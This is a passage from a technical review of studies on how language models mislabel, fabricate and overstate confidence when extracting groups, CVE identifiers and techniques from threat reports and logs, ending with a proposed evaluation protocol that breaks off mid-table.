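When models extract names and identifiers from threat reports, most of their mistakes are groups or vulnerabilities that the report mentions in connection with another attack. Invented names are rare in Qian's study, the most detailed one of these errors, whereas small models that read malicious scripts often listed addresses with no basis in the code. One likely reason for the difference is that threat reports usually print group names and CVE identifiers in plain text, so a model seldom has to work them out. But the two results also come from different models, and Qian's were not small.

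### Long lists with a few right answers

Qian used the public collection that Mezzi and colleagues had audited, which covers 354 attack campaigns in 315 reports and ends around 2021. Qian mainly tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheapest hosted models from their developers, and used OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison. The models read each report in segments of up to 40,000 tokens and listed the attacking groups, the CVE identifiers and the techniques the attackers used to get in. Qian registered the pass marks before running the tests, which stops a researcher from choosing them to suit the results.

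The table shows the results for the 93 reports in the test set.

| Item | Precision, DeepSeek | Recall, DeepSeek | Precision, GLM | Recall, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 33.6% | 95.7% | 28.4% | 97.8% |
| CVE identifiers | 6.2% | 85.5% | 6.9% | 88.4% |
| Entry techniques | 29.7% | 80.6% | 17.4% | 80.6% |

The models found most of the items in the gold labels but also listed many that the labels don't contain. The labels include only the main items in each campaign, with at most two CVE identifiers per report, but GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 on average. The flagship model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was no more selective, finding 89.9% of the labelled CVE identifiers with a precision of 5.7%.

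Some apparent errors were only differences in naming. Security companies name hacking groups independently, so a report may use the name Winnti Group when the gold label is APT41. When Qian counted such names as matches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average F1 score for groups rose by 0.15.

### Searching for the wrong answers

To find out where the false positives came from, Qian searched for each one in its report. The search was lenient enough to match, for example, identifiers garbled by PDF conversion and older CVE identifiers with the prefix "CAN-". It found 99.7% of the wrong CVE identifiers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol in the reports, and 99.8% of those from GLM-5.3-Flash.

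Those percentages apply only to CVE identifiers, although the paper's introduction uses them for false positives in general. The share of unsupported output reached 11.2% elsewhere in the search. Techniques are probably harder to find than CVE identifiers, which have a fixed format, because a report may describe a technique in its own words.

Because a text search can't show whether an item belongs to the incident, Qian also sampled 360 answers from the two cheaper models, 60 for each combination of model and item type. The sample included every wrong answer that the search had not found.

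Annotators then checked whether the report mentions each item, whether the item belongs to the incident, and whether the answer correctly connects the item to the incident. An answer would fail the last check if, for example, two groups took part in a break-in and the model attributed one group's actions to the other.

The annotators were two language models, kimi-k3 and minimax-m3, from developers whose models were not tested. A third model settled 36 clear disagreements, and 27 borderline cases were resolved against the tested model under a fixed rule.

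Qian measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether an item belongs to the incident, kappa was 0.79 without the borderline cases and 0.68 with them. The annotation passed because Qian had registered the pass mark of 0.7 for the version without borderline cases, but that version leaves out the hardest judgements.

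### Mostly background, rarely invented

The sample contained far more unsupported answers than a random sample would, so Qian weighted the results to represent the full set of answers. The middle column of the table gives the published shares, which include answers that match the gold labels. Those answers are not false positives, so the last column gives the shares recalculated without them.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Share of false positives |
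|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Belongs to the incident but missing from the gold labels | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| Correct and in the gold labels | 10.0% | – |
| In the gold labels, but annotators judged it irrelevant | 2.7% | – |
| No support in the text | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Unresolved | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Belongs to the incident, but wrongly connected to it | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The paper presents the middle column as a breakdown of the false positives, which is not strictly right because 10.0% of the answers in it were correct. Removing only those would give 72.9% background mentions, 22.1% gold-scope gaps and 1.3% unsupported answers, so the unsupported share would barely change.

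Gold-scope gaps are arguably not errors, since the annotators agreed that the items belonged to the incident. Without them, about 97% of the false positives are background mentions and about 2% have no support in the text.

Narrow labels explain only part of the low precision. Counting the gold-scope gaps as correct would raise the share of correct answers to only about 30%. The labels also make progress hard to see. Based on the weighted shares, a model that listed every relevant item in this set and no background mentions would have a precision of only about 33%.

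The weighted shares mostly describe CVE identifiers, because the models listed so many of them. Judging by its precision for groups, GLM-5.3-Flash listed roughly four group names per report, compared with 15 CVE identifiers. The finding that only 1% of wrong answers lack support may therefore not hold for a team that mainly wants the names of groups or techniques.

Qian repeated the annotation on 30 newer reports from 2022 to 2025. Background mentions were again the largest category, at 51.2% of the false positives. The annotators agreed less often this time, with a kappa of 0.53 even without borderline cases.

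### How much the low share proves

Because the search was lenient, the 1.2% is a minimum for unsupported answers. The 37 unsupported answers in the sample were not necessarily all invented, since some may be standard names for techniques that the reports describe in other words.

Correct answers can also be missing from the text. Five of the reports concern the Gamaredon group but call its campaign "Operation Armageddon" and never name the group. A model that links the campaign to Gamaredon from memory is right, but a search of the report would find nothing to support its answer.

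The figure also covers only the extracted names and identifiers, not the sentences the models cited as evidence for them. In most settings, less than half of that evidence matched the report. The average match rate ranged from 19% to 51%, depending on the model, the set of reports and how close a match Qian required. Under the strictest matching requirement, the flagship was only slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

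Part of the problem was in the measurement, because line breaks in the PDF files had cut sentences in two. Repairing them raised the match rate from 4.6% to 22% in a trial on 30 reports. Qian attributes most of the remaining mismatches to models giving a technique's catalogue name instead of the report's wording. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, most of the remaining mismatches are harmless. But Qian did not count how many cited sentences were reworded and how many were made up, so the rate of fabricated evidence is unknown.

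Using language models as annotators is another weakness, because they may share blind spots with the models under test. An annotator that confuses being mentioned with being involved might miss the same confusion in another model's answer. Qian plans to have people check some of the labels. Aguilar (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as a Bridge Between Cyber Threats and Business Risk*, tests a single open-weight model that organisations can run themselves. The model handles real incident reports under five increasingly sophisticated prompts. An AI system and an independent human analyst both score its output against a rubric, which makes it possible to see where they disagree.

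Qian's results also don't show that background mentions are a particular weakness of small models. The two main subjects are cheap hosted services, not models with 8 billion parameters, and the flagship model had the same low precision and the same tiny share of untraceable CVE identifiers. A model small enough to run locally might make the same mistakes more often or invent more.

### High confidence in nearly everything

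The models' average stated confidence ranged from 80% to more than 90%, while their accuracy ranged from 5% to 32%. More than 97% of the individual confidence figures were 80% or higher, so an analyst could not use them to tell strong answers from weak ones.

Sampling consistency was much closer to accuracy. The table shows the expected calibration error for both measures on the other 222 reports in the collection.

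| Item | Stated confidence, DeepSeek | Consistency, DeepSeek | Stated confidence, GLM | Consistency, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| CVE identifiers | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Entry techniques | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The gap is widest for CVE identifiers. About 5% of them were correct, so an error of 0.94 for stated confidence means that DeepSeek-V4-Flash stated close to 100% confidence on average. An error of 0.16 for consistency means that an identifier appeared, on average, in only about one in five repeated runs.

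Consistency also helps with sorting answers. Qian compared the precision of the highest-scoring 30% of answers with that of all answers, and set a threshold of a 10-point gain. In the test set, consistency met this threshold for both models and all three item types, with gains of 12 to 23 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stated confidence never met it. GLM-5.3-Flash's stated confidence gained 32 points on groups, more than consistency did, so stated confidence can sometimes be useful.

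For groups, counting how often the report mentions a name worked better than either measure, with gains of 34 and 37 points. A report tends to repeat the name of the group it is about. The same count made the ranking of techniques worse, since a technique's catalogue name may not appear in the report.

In a simulation, an analyst who checked the most consistent 20% of the CVE identifiers would have seen 96% of the correct ones, but most of the identifiers near the top of the list would still have been wrong. For groups, errors were especially common at the very top of the list, where 11 of the first 13 names were wrong. A model can misread a report the same way every time, and Qian found that false sentences added to reports can also mislead it consistently.

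### Why correcting the labels helped one measure

Qian's corrected labels brought sampling consistency (how often a model repeats an answer across samples) closer to accuracy in most cases, because the models were most consistent about items that belonged to the incident but were missing from the original labels. Of the false positives under the original labels, 62% of those the models repeated most often belonged to the incident, compared with 26% of those they repeated least.

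Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 match the gold labels, 20 belong to the incident but are missing from the labels, and 70 are background mentions. It repeats the first two groups in every run and the background mentions in one run out of five. It states 90% confidence in all 100 answers.

| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 30% |
| ECE, consistency | 0.34 | 0.14 |
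| ECE, stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With the original labels, the model seems to repeat 20 wrong answers in every run. When the labels count those answers as correct, all 30 of the answers it repeats in every run are right, and the only remaining errors are background mentions that appear occasionally. Stated confidence also becomes more accurate in this example, but it is still 60 points too high because the model gives background mentions the same confidence as its other answers.

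The narrow labels caused part of the gap, so the evidence that the models' repeated answers are overconfident is weaker than the evidence about their stated confidence.

### Repairs for groups but not vulnerabilities

Qian also tried to reduce the errors by changing the input. One version added three related passages from elsewhere in the same report. Another asked for up to five points of reasoning, with supporting sentences, before the answer. A third asked for only the main items, and a fourth allowed at most three items. The table shows average F1 scores on 90 reports.

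| Version | Groups, DeepSeek | Groups, GLM | CVE, DeepSeek | CVE, GLM | Techniques, DeepSeek | Techniques, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Added passages | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Reasoning first | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Main items only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| At most three items | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

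Asking for the main items improved results most for groups. Some of the extra names in the original lists therefore came from an unclear request, and the models could often pick out the main group when asked to.

Nothing helped much with CVE identifiers. Qian's explanation is that the gold labels count only a few of the vulnerabilities that reports discuss. The limit of three items raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall precision on CVE identifiers from 6% to 38%, but its average F1 score barely changed. The model listed fewer identifiers without getting better at choosing the right ones. A shorter list might still help a security team, because each wrong entry takes time to check.

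The same fix can also help one model and harm another. Reasoning before answering raised GLM-5.3-Flash's score for techniques from 0.31 to 0.37 but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 0.39 to 0.28.

### Open models with a fixed list of techniques

Small open-weight models do badly on threat reports even when they have little chance to invent anything. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the full list of 211 ATT&CK techniques, to prevent them from making any up, and asked which techniques each of 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports described. Of those sentences, 795 describe no technique.

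The best F1 score was 0.22, from DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. Across different prompts and settings, average scores were 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.13 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.02 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B did far better on multiple-choice questions, but it is much harder to choose from 211 options when any number of them, including none, may be correct.

Two of the small models made opposite errors. Gemma 3 12B listed too many techniques, with precision of about 10% and recall of about 22%. GPT-OSS-20B listed almost none and found at most 4% of the correct ones. Only 12% to 27% of the techniques it did list were correct.

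Some errors came from matching words instead of meaning. One report said that attackers had "staged" ransomware on several machines, meaning they copied it there. Gemma 3 27B answered "Data Staged", a technique for gathering stolen files before sending them out. Llama 3.1 70B answered "Hijack Execution Flow" for a sentence that contained the words "evade" and "execution" but that the experts had labelled as describing no technique. Ryan and colleagues call this second answer a hallucination. Under a definition based on provenance, it is a misclassification, because the technique is real and was on the list.

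The gold labels sometimes omit uncertainty expressed in the sentences. One report said that a campaign was "likely delivered via an email" with a link. The label is simply Phishing, and DeepSeek-V2.5 lost marks for answering that no technique applied. It may have misread the sentence or been cautious. In such cases, a scoring system that accepts only the firm answer rewards overclaiming.

People also find the task difficult. Agreement between the two annotators averaged a kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques and was below 0.7 for 49 of them. Disputed labels may therefore explain part of the models' low scores, but they could hardly explain a score as low as 0.09.

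Larger models generally did better in this test, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between size and F1. The correlation is based on seven models and has exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 70B narrowly beating GPT-OSS-120B. It is compatible with Qian's result for the flagship. Matching a sentence to a catalogue depends on knowing the catalogue, and larger models may know it better. Judging which of a long report's CVE identifiers belong to the incident is a different skill, and Qian's narrow labels would hide some of any improvement.

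Ryan and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge by giving Llama 3.1 70B the five technique descriptions most similar to each sentence. Its F1 score rose to 0.32, from at most 0.21 without the descriptions, mostly because the model found more of the correct techniques. Its precision was 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the techniques it named were still wrong. The researchers did not record the models' confidence, so the test measures how often open models are wrong about real techniques, but not whether they are overconfident.

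### Suspicious names in system logs

Models make a similar mistake with logs by treating a suspicious name as proof of an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick on system logs from 51 scenarios, some harmless and some containing attacks. The tasks were to decide whether an alert was real, or to find where an attacker had kept access, moved to another machine or taken data. None of the five models is small by this report's definition.

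The models' false positives appear to overlap very little. Of the distinct errors, 350 were each made by only one or two models, and just 19 by four or more. Anand and colleagues suggest that a team could reduce false alarms by combining several models, for example by acting only when most agree.

The overlap is greater than those totals suggest. On the alert task, the harmless logs from a public dataset were split into 145 pieces. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115 of them as attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, so both must have flagged at least 86 of the same pieces. The other three models raised only 48 alarms in total. Four models could agree on a piece only if at least two of these three flagged it, so they could have agreed on at most 24. They agreed on 14. A vote would still remove many false alarms, but a second model from the same developer would add little.

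Anand and colleagues checked the models' explanations for the 19 widely shared errors against the logs. In 18 cases, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as "the most damning evidence" of an attack. GPT-5 noted that the same task ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat, and inferred from the name that the file deleted security records. The task and the file were both in the logs, but they were part of normal activity in this dataset. These conclusions were too strong because a name alone doesn't show what a program did, much less that an attacker ran it.

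More specific instructions reduced such errors. A revised prompt gave examples of what attackers do and told the models to ignore some common harmless activity, such as temporary files when looking for data theft. GPT-5 mini's F1 score for finding data theft rose from 0.12 to 0.62, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.04 to 0.40. On the alert task, the same revision helped Llama but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse.

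The models also rated each finding as low, medium or high suspicion, and Anand and colleagues counted only the high ratings as attacks. Counting the medium ratings too usually added false alarms and often detected no more real attacks. The ratings therefore carried some information, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 80% of the harmless pieces as high suspicion.

Four of the 19 shared errors may not be errors. They involved activity that the dataset labels harmless, such as disabling system integrity checks and changing Outlook's spam settings. An analyst who saw only the logs might also have wanted to investigate. Whether the alerts were false depends on who made the changes and why, which the logs do not record.

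## Why do models state wrong answers with confidence?

Language models learn to produce likely text whether or not they have learned the facts, and most tests reward guessing over answering "I don't know". The later training that turns a model into an assistant also raises its confidence in both wrong and right answers. Small models are less accurate than large ones but usually state about the same confidence, so they are more overconfident. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, not security tasks.

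### Errors from accurate training data

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then uses sample answers and feedback to turn this base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause errors even if every statement in the collection were true. Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Leaving out two terms that are usually small, they prove that:

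share of written statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

A model that sorts badly must therefore also write falsehoods. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and easier for spelling, which has rules a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The serial number in a CVE identifier is just as arbitrary, so models will probably also make errors about flaws that few documents mention.

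Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts them correctly. A small model's failure to decode a malicious script is probably more like this counting error than like a failure to recall someone's birthday.

A program could avoid such errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The proof explains why base models make errors, but not why assistants still state wrong answers after post-training.

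### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is unsure about 40 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each correctly would earn about 10 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

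Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold chosen by the tester. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. A model should therefore answer only if p is greater than t.

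At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper printed 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2. A security team could set the penalty according to the damage its own errors would do. If the damage from blocking a harmless address is three times the benefit of blocking a malicious one, the threshold is 0.75.

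### Small models and stated penalties

Telling a small model about the penalty does not make it follow the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

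| Prompt | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. They also barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right.

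The models that abstained so often did so more than was sensible, answering only 7% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5. Moon also asked each model whether its answers were correct, converted its replies into probabilities using labelled answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. With this method, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

These results do not refute the argument about incentives, because Kalai and colleagues want developers to use such scoring while they build models, whereas Moon only described it in a prompt for most of the models. Moon also trained one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to abstain at two thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but Moon trained it only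 once. Neither paper tests the argument directly by training the same model under both scoring systems and comparing the results.

The trained abstention was also fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, the version trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions to answering more than 93% at a threshold of 0.75. Security prompts often ask for short, structured output, so a team should test abstention with the exact prompt it will use.

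### What post-training does to confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The table shows the models' error counts. Its last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show the share of near-certain answers that were wrong.

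| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, partly because the models were near-certain more often, including when they were right. Near-certainty also became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. Two people checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were false statements, so faulty scoring does not explain the increase.

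The chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, might explain some of this overconfidence. Huang and colleagues removed it for three post-trained models and still counted 4.1 to 13.7 times as many near-certain errors as for the base models. They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase. Their counts support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples, which the post-trained models' prompt without a template lacked.

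Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also found that both post-training and the template matter. The six open-weight models they tested were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in the same answers from a user. Developers can reduce this bias without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's when they ask the model how likely the answer is to be right.

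Huang and colleagues tested each published stage of Tulu 3, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B, to see which stages of post-training increase confident errors. The base model gave 63 wrong answers with near certainty. Training on sample answers raised this number to 258, then training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 852. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length do not explain the rise.

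The researchers mainly attribute this overconfidence to training on pairs of better and worse answers. The standard method rewards a model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the two answers and sets no limit on that gap, so the model can keep raising its confidence without learning any new facts. When the researchers capped the gap, Mistral-7B made 35% fewer near-certain errors than with the standard method after eight passes through the data, but only 2% fewer after one pass. The missing limit may therefore matter mainly in long training runs.

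The exact multiples may be unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The post-trained Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 near-certain errors in one table and 924 in another. The tables also differ on whether post-training lowered or raised accuracy, but all of them show a large increase in near-certain errors.

### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when the same question is repeated. An evaluator collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates:

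semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times which flaw an intruder used. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers name the same flaw, and 1.03 if five name one flaw, three another and two a third. The method assumes that a model without the necessary knowledge will give varying answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent.

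Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether a score like this detects errors. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer. It is 1 if the score separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly and 0.5 if the score does no better than chance.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones. They also took questions that the models had answered wrongly with near certainty and repeated each one ten times, with some randomness. Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer 68.4% of the time and the correct answer only about 7% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72.3% and about 6%.

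A model can therefore repeat a fabrication consistently and with confidence. It might name the invented CVE-2026-99417 in all ten runs, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. Agreement between runs shows that the model strongly favours an answer, but not that the source supports it. Another run would probably repeat the error, but looking up the identifier would expose it.

Repeated sampling can still be useful, since near-certain errors were only about a tenth of Mistral-7B's errors. The paper also gives no detailed results behind the 0.78 and 0.51. Its published tables cover a related measure, agreement between runs, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. But they include only answers that were already near-certain, and we would expect most of those to repeat whether right or wrong. In Qian's tests on threat reports, by contrast, consistency helped pick out the correct items, and those models had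 also gone through post-training.

Moon found a milder effect of post-training on multiple-choice questions. Training on pairs of answers increased overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. But the AUROC changed by less than 0.02, so ranking answers by confidence still separated right from wrong about as well as before. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the added calibration error.

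The two findings are compatible. If post-training raises all confidence scores together, many more errors pass a fixed threshold of 95%, even though the answers' ranking by confidence stays the same. A team can correct for this by setting its threshold using labelled answers from the post-trained model, but this won't filter out errors that score as highly as the right answers.

### Less knowledge or worse judgement?

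Small models could be more overconfident than large ones for two reasons. They may get more answers wrong while stating the same confidence, or their stated confidence may be a poorer guide to which answers are right.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared 11 models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence as a number. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family on questions about common misconceptions.

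| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.4% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 42.9% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 59.0% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 69.2% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 78.5% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to the confidence they stated. They did not hedge more than the smaller models. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both of Shen's sets of questions.

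*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared question sets and found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88%. The models were overconfident on some difficult sets but underconfident on sets where they did well.

In the AUROC column, stated confidence detected errors slightly better in the larger models, which offers some support for the second explanation. However, the smallest model's accuracy was no better than chance, so it may have had little knowledge to judge. Knowing more did not guarantee useful confidence either. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of school science questions correctly, but its stated confidence detected errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

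Small models look much better at judging their own answers when researchers ignore the confidence the models state. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) mostly asked models to judge their own answers, then read the probabilities of the tokens in the judgement. On medical exam questions, Ministral-3-3B was right about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 45%, but the small model's best AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4.1. Its AUROC was also higher than GPT-4.1's on general academic questions, but lower on questions about common misconceptions.

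Those figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of nine scoring methods for each model and question set. The models also came from different families, so the study does not isolate the effect of size. Still, it suggests that a small model can contain useful information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap inside models that answered unanswerable questions.

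Other comparisons within families are less tidy:

- *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found severe overconfidence in the stated figures of smaller models but not in those of the 70-billion-parameter version. On its other measures, calibration did not improve steadily with size.
- *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration improved with size in most families, but that the newer Gemma 3 models were worse calibrated than the original Gemma models.

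How firmly a model words an answer can also be uninformative about whether the answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether they used firm or hedged language.

Overall, the evidence favours the first explanation for stated confidence. Small models know less than larger ones but state nearly the same confidence. The evidence that they are also worse at judging their own answers is mixed and depends on how researchers measure confidence.

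### Storing weights at lower precision

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so organisations often quantize models to run them on ordinary hardware.

The effect of quantization on calibration varies. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4 percentage points, and average confidence tended to fall slightly at 4 bits. Calibration stayed the same or worsened for the two Qwen models but tended to improve for Mistral-7B. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit quantization increased calibration error, most of all where the model was already uncertain.

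Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays about the same. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulated quantization of Qwen3-0.6B. At 8 bits, accuracy stayed at about 50%, but 5% of the answers changed. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8%, and about half of the answers differed from the 8-bit version's. The model is very small and the simulation used plain rounding, so the effects should be smaller with larger models and better quantization methods.

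A calibration result for the original weights may therefore not hold for the compressed version that a team runs. Neither experiment measured how often a quantized model declines to answer, and a search found no other study that did.

### Missing evidence from security tasks

A search also found no study that compares a small model's calibration or abstention before and after security training. The closest evidence comes from Canale's alert-triage models, which copied the single confidence figure in their training examples, and from Mezzi and colleagues, who found that further training mostly worsened the calibration of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

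Training examples with varied confidence figures might not solve the problem either. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state probabilities based on how likely its answers were to be right. In two of three attempts, the model learned to state 29% for almost every answer. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

The studies of post-training and model size also used questions that models had to answer from memory or by choosing from a list. An analyst usually gives the model a report or log to read, and many of the resulting errors involve real items from the wrong context. Post-training might make models just as confident about those errors, but none of these studies tested this.

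Confidence thresholds chosen on one set of general questions did not work even on another set of general questions. Shen used school science questions to choose thresholds meant to keep errors below 20%, then applied them to the questions about misconceptions. All five models had error rates above 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B got about half of its accepted answers wrong.

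## Which evaluation designs separate the two failures?

To separate fabrication from overconfidence, an evaluator has to create situations in which the two failures produce different answers. In the protocol below, the evaluator gives a model several versions of the same report, some of which lack the answer. The evaluator also judges the source of each claim separately from how firmly the model worded it.

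### Labelling each claim

Suppose a model summarises the Ostrell Freight incident as "The intruder entered through the Citrix gateway, exploited CVE-2023-3519 and sent the customer records to files.example.org." Evaluators label the answer in five steps.

1. Split the answer into single claims. This one contains three: the way in, the vulnerability and the destination of the records.
2. Trace each claim to the report, the prompt or a public registry.
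3. Decide whether the claim is correct for the incident in question.
4. Rate how firmly the model words the claim, from 1 (possible) through 2 (probable) to 3 (fact).
5. Rate how strongly the report supports the claim on the same scale, with 0 for no support.

A claim is an overclaim if its wording has a higher rating than its support.

| Claim | Origin | Correct for this incident? | Wording | Support | Label |
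|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered through the Citrix gateway | Report | Yes | 3 | 3 | Sound |
| Exploited CVE-2023-3519 | Report, but about 2023 | Not established | 3 | 0 | Overclaim |
| Sent the records to files.example.org | Nowhere | Not established | 3 | 0 | Fabrication and overclaim |

The last claim has both labels. To count each error once, evaluators can put every fabrication in one group and overclaims about traceable content in another. Some errors belong in neither group, such as listing a real domain as an IP address.

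One person should trace the claims and another should rate how confidently they are worded, because a rater who knows that an address is invented may read the sentence as bolder than it is. The rater can work from a version with names and identifiers blanked out, such as "The intruder exploited [identifier]."

Evaluators should also have the model output a confidence percentage for every claim, so they can calculate the expected calibration error over right and wrong claims together.

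### Four versions of one report

Each version of the Ostrell report is paired with the same question, "Which vulnerability did the intruder exploit in March 2026?" The prompt allows the answer "The report does not identify it." CVE-2025-5777, which appears in two versions, is another real flaw in Citrix gateways.

| Version | What the report says about the March 2026 flaw | Mentions the 2023 break-in? | Right answer |
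|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present | "The intruder exploited CVE-2025-5777." | Yes | CVE-2025-5777 |
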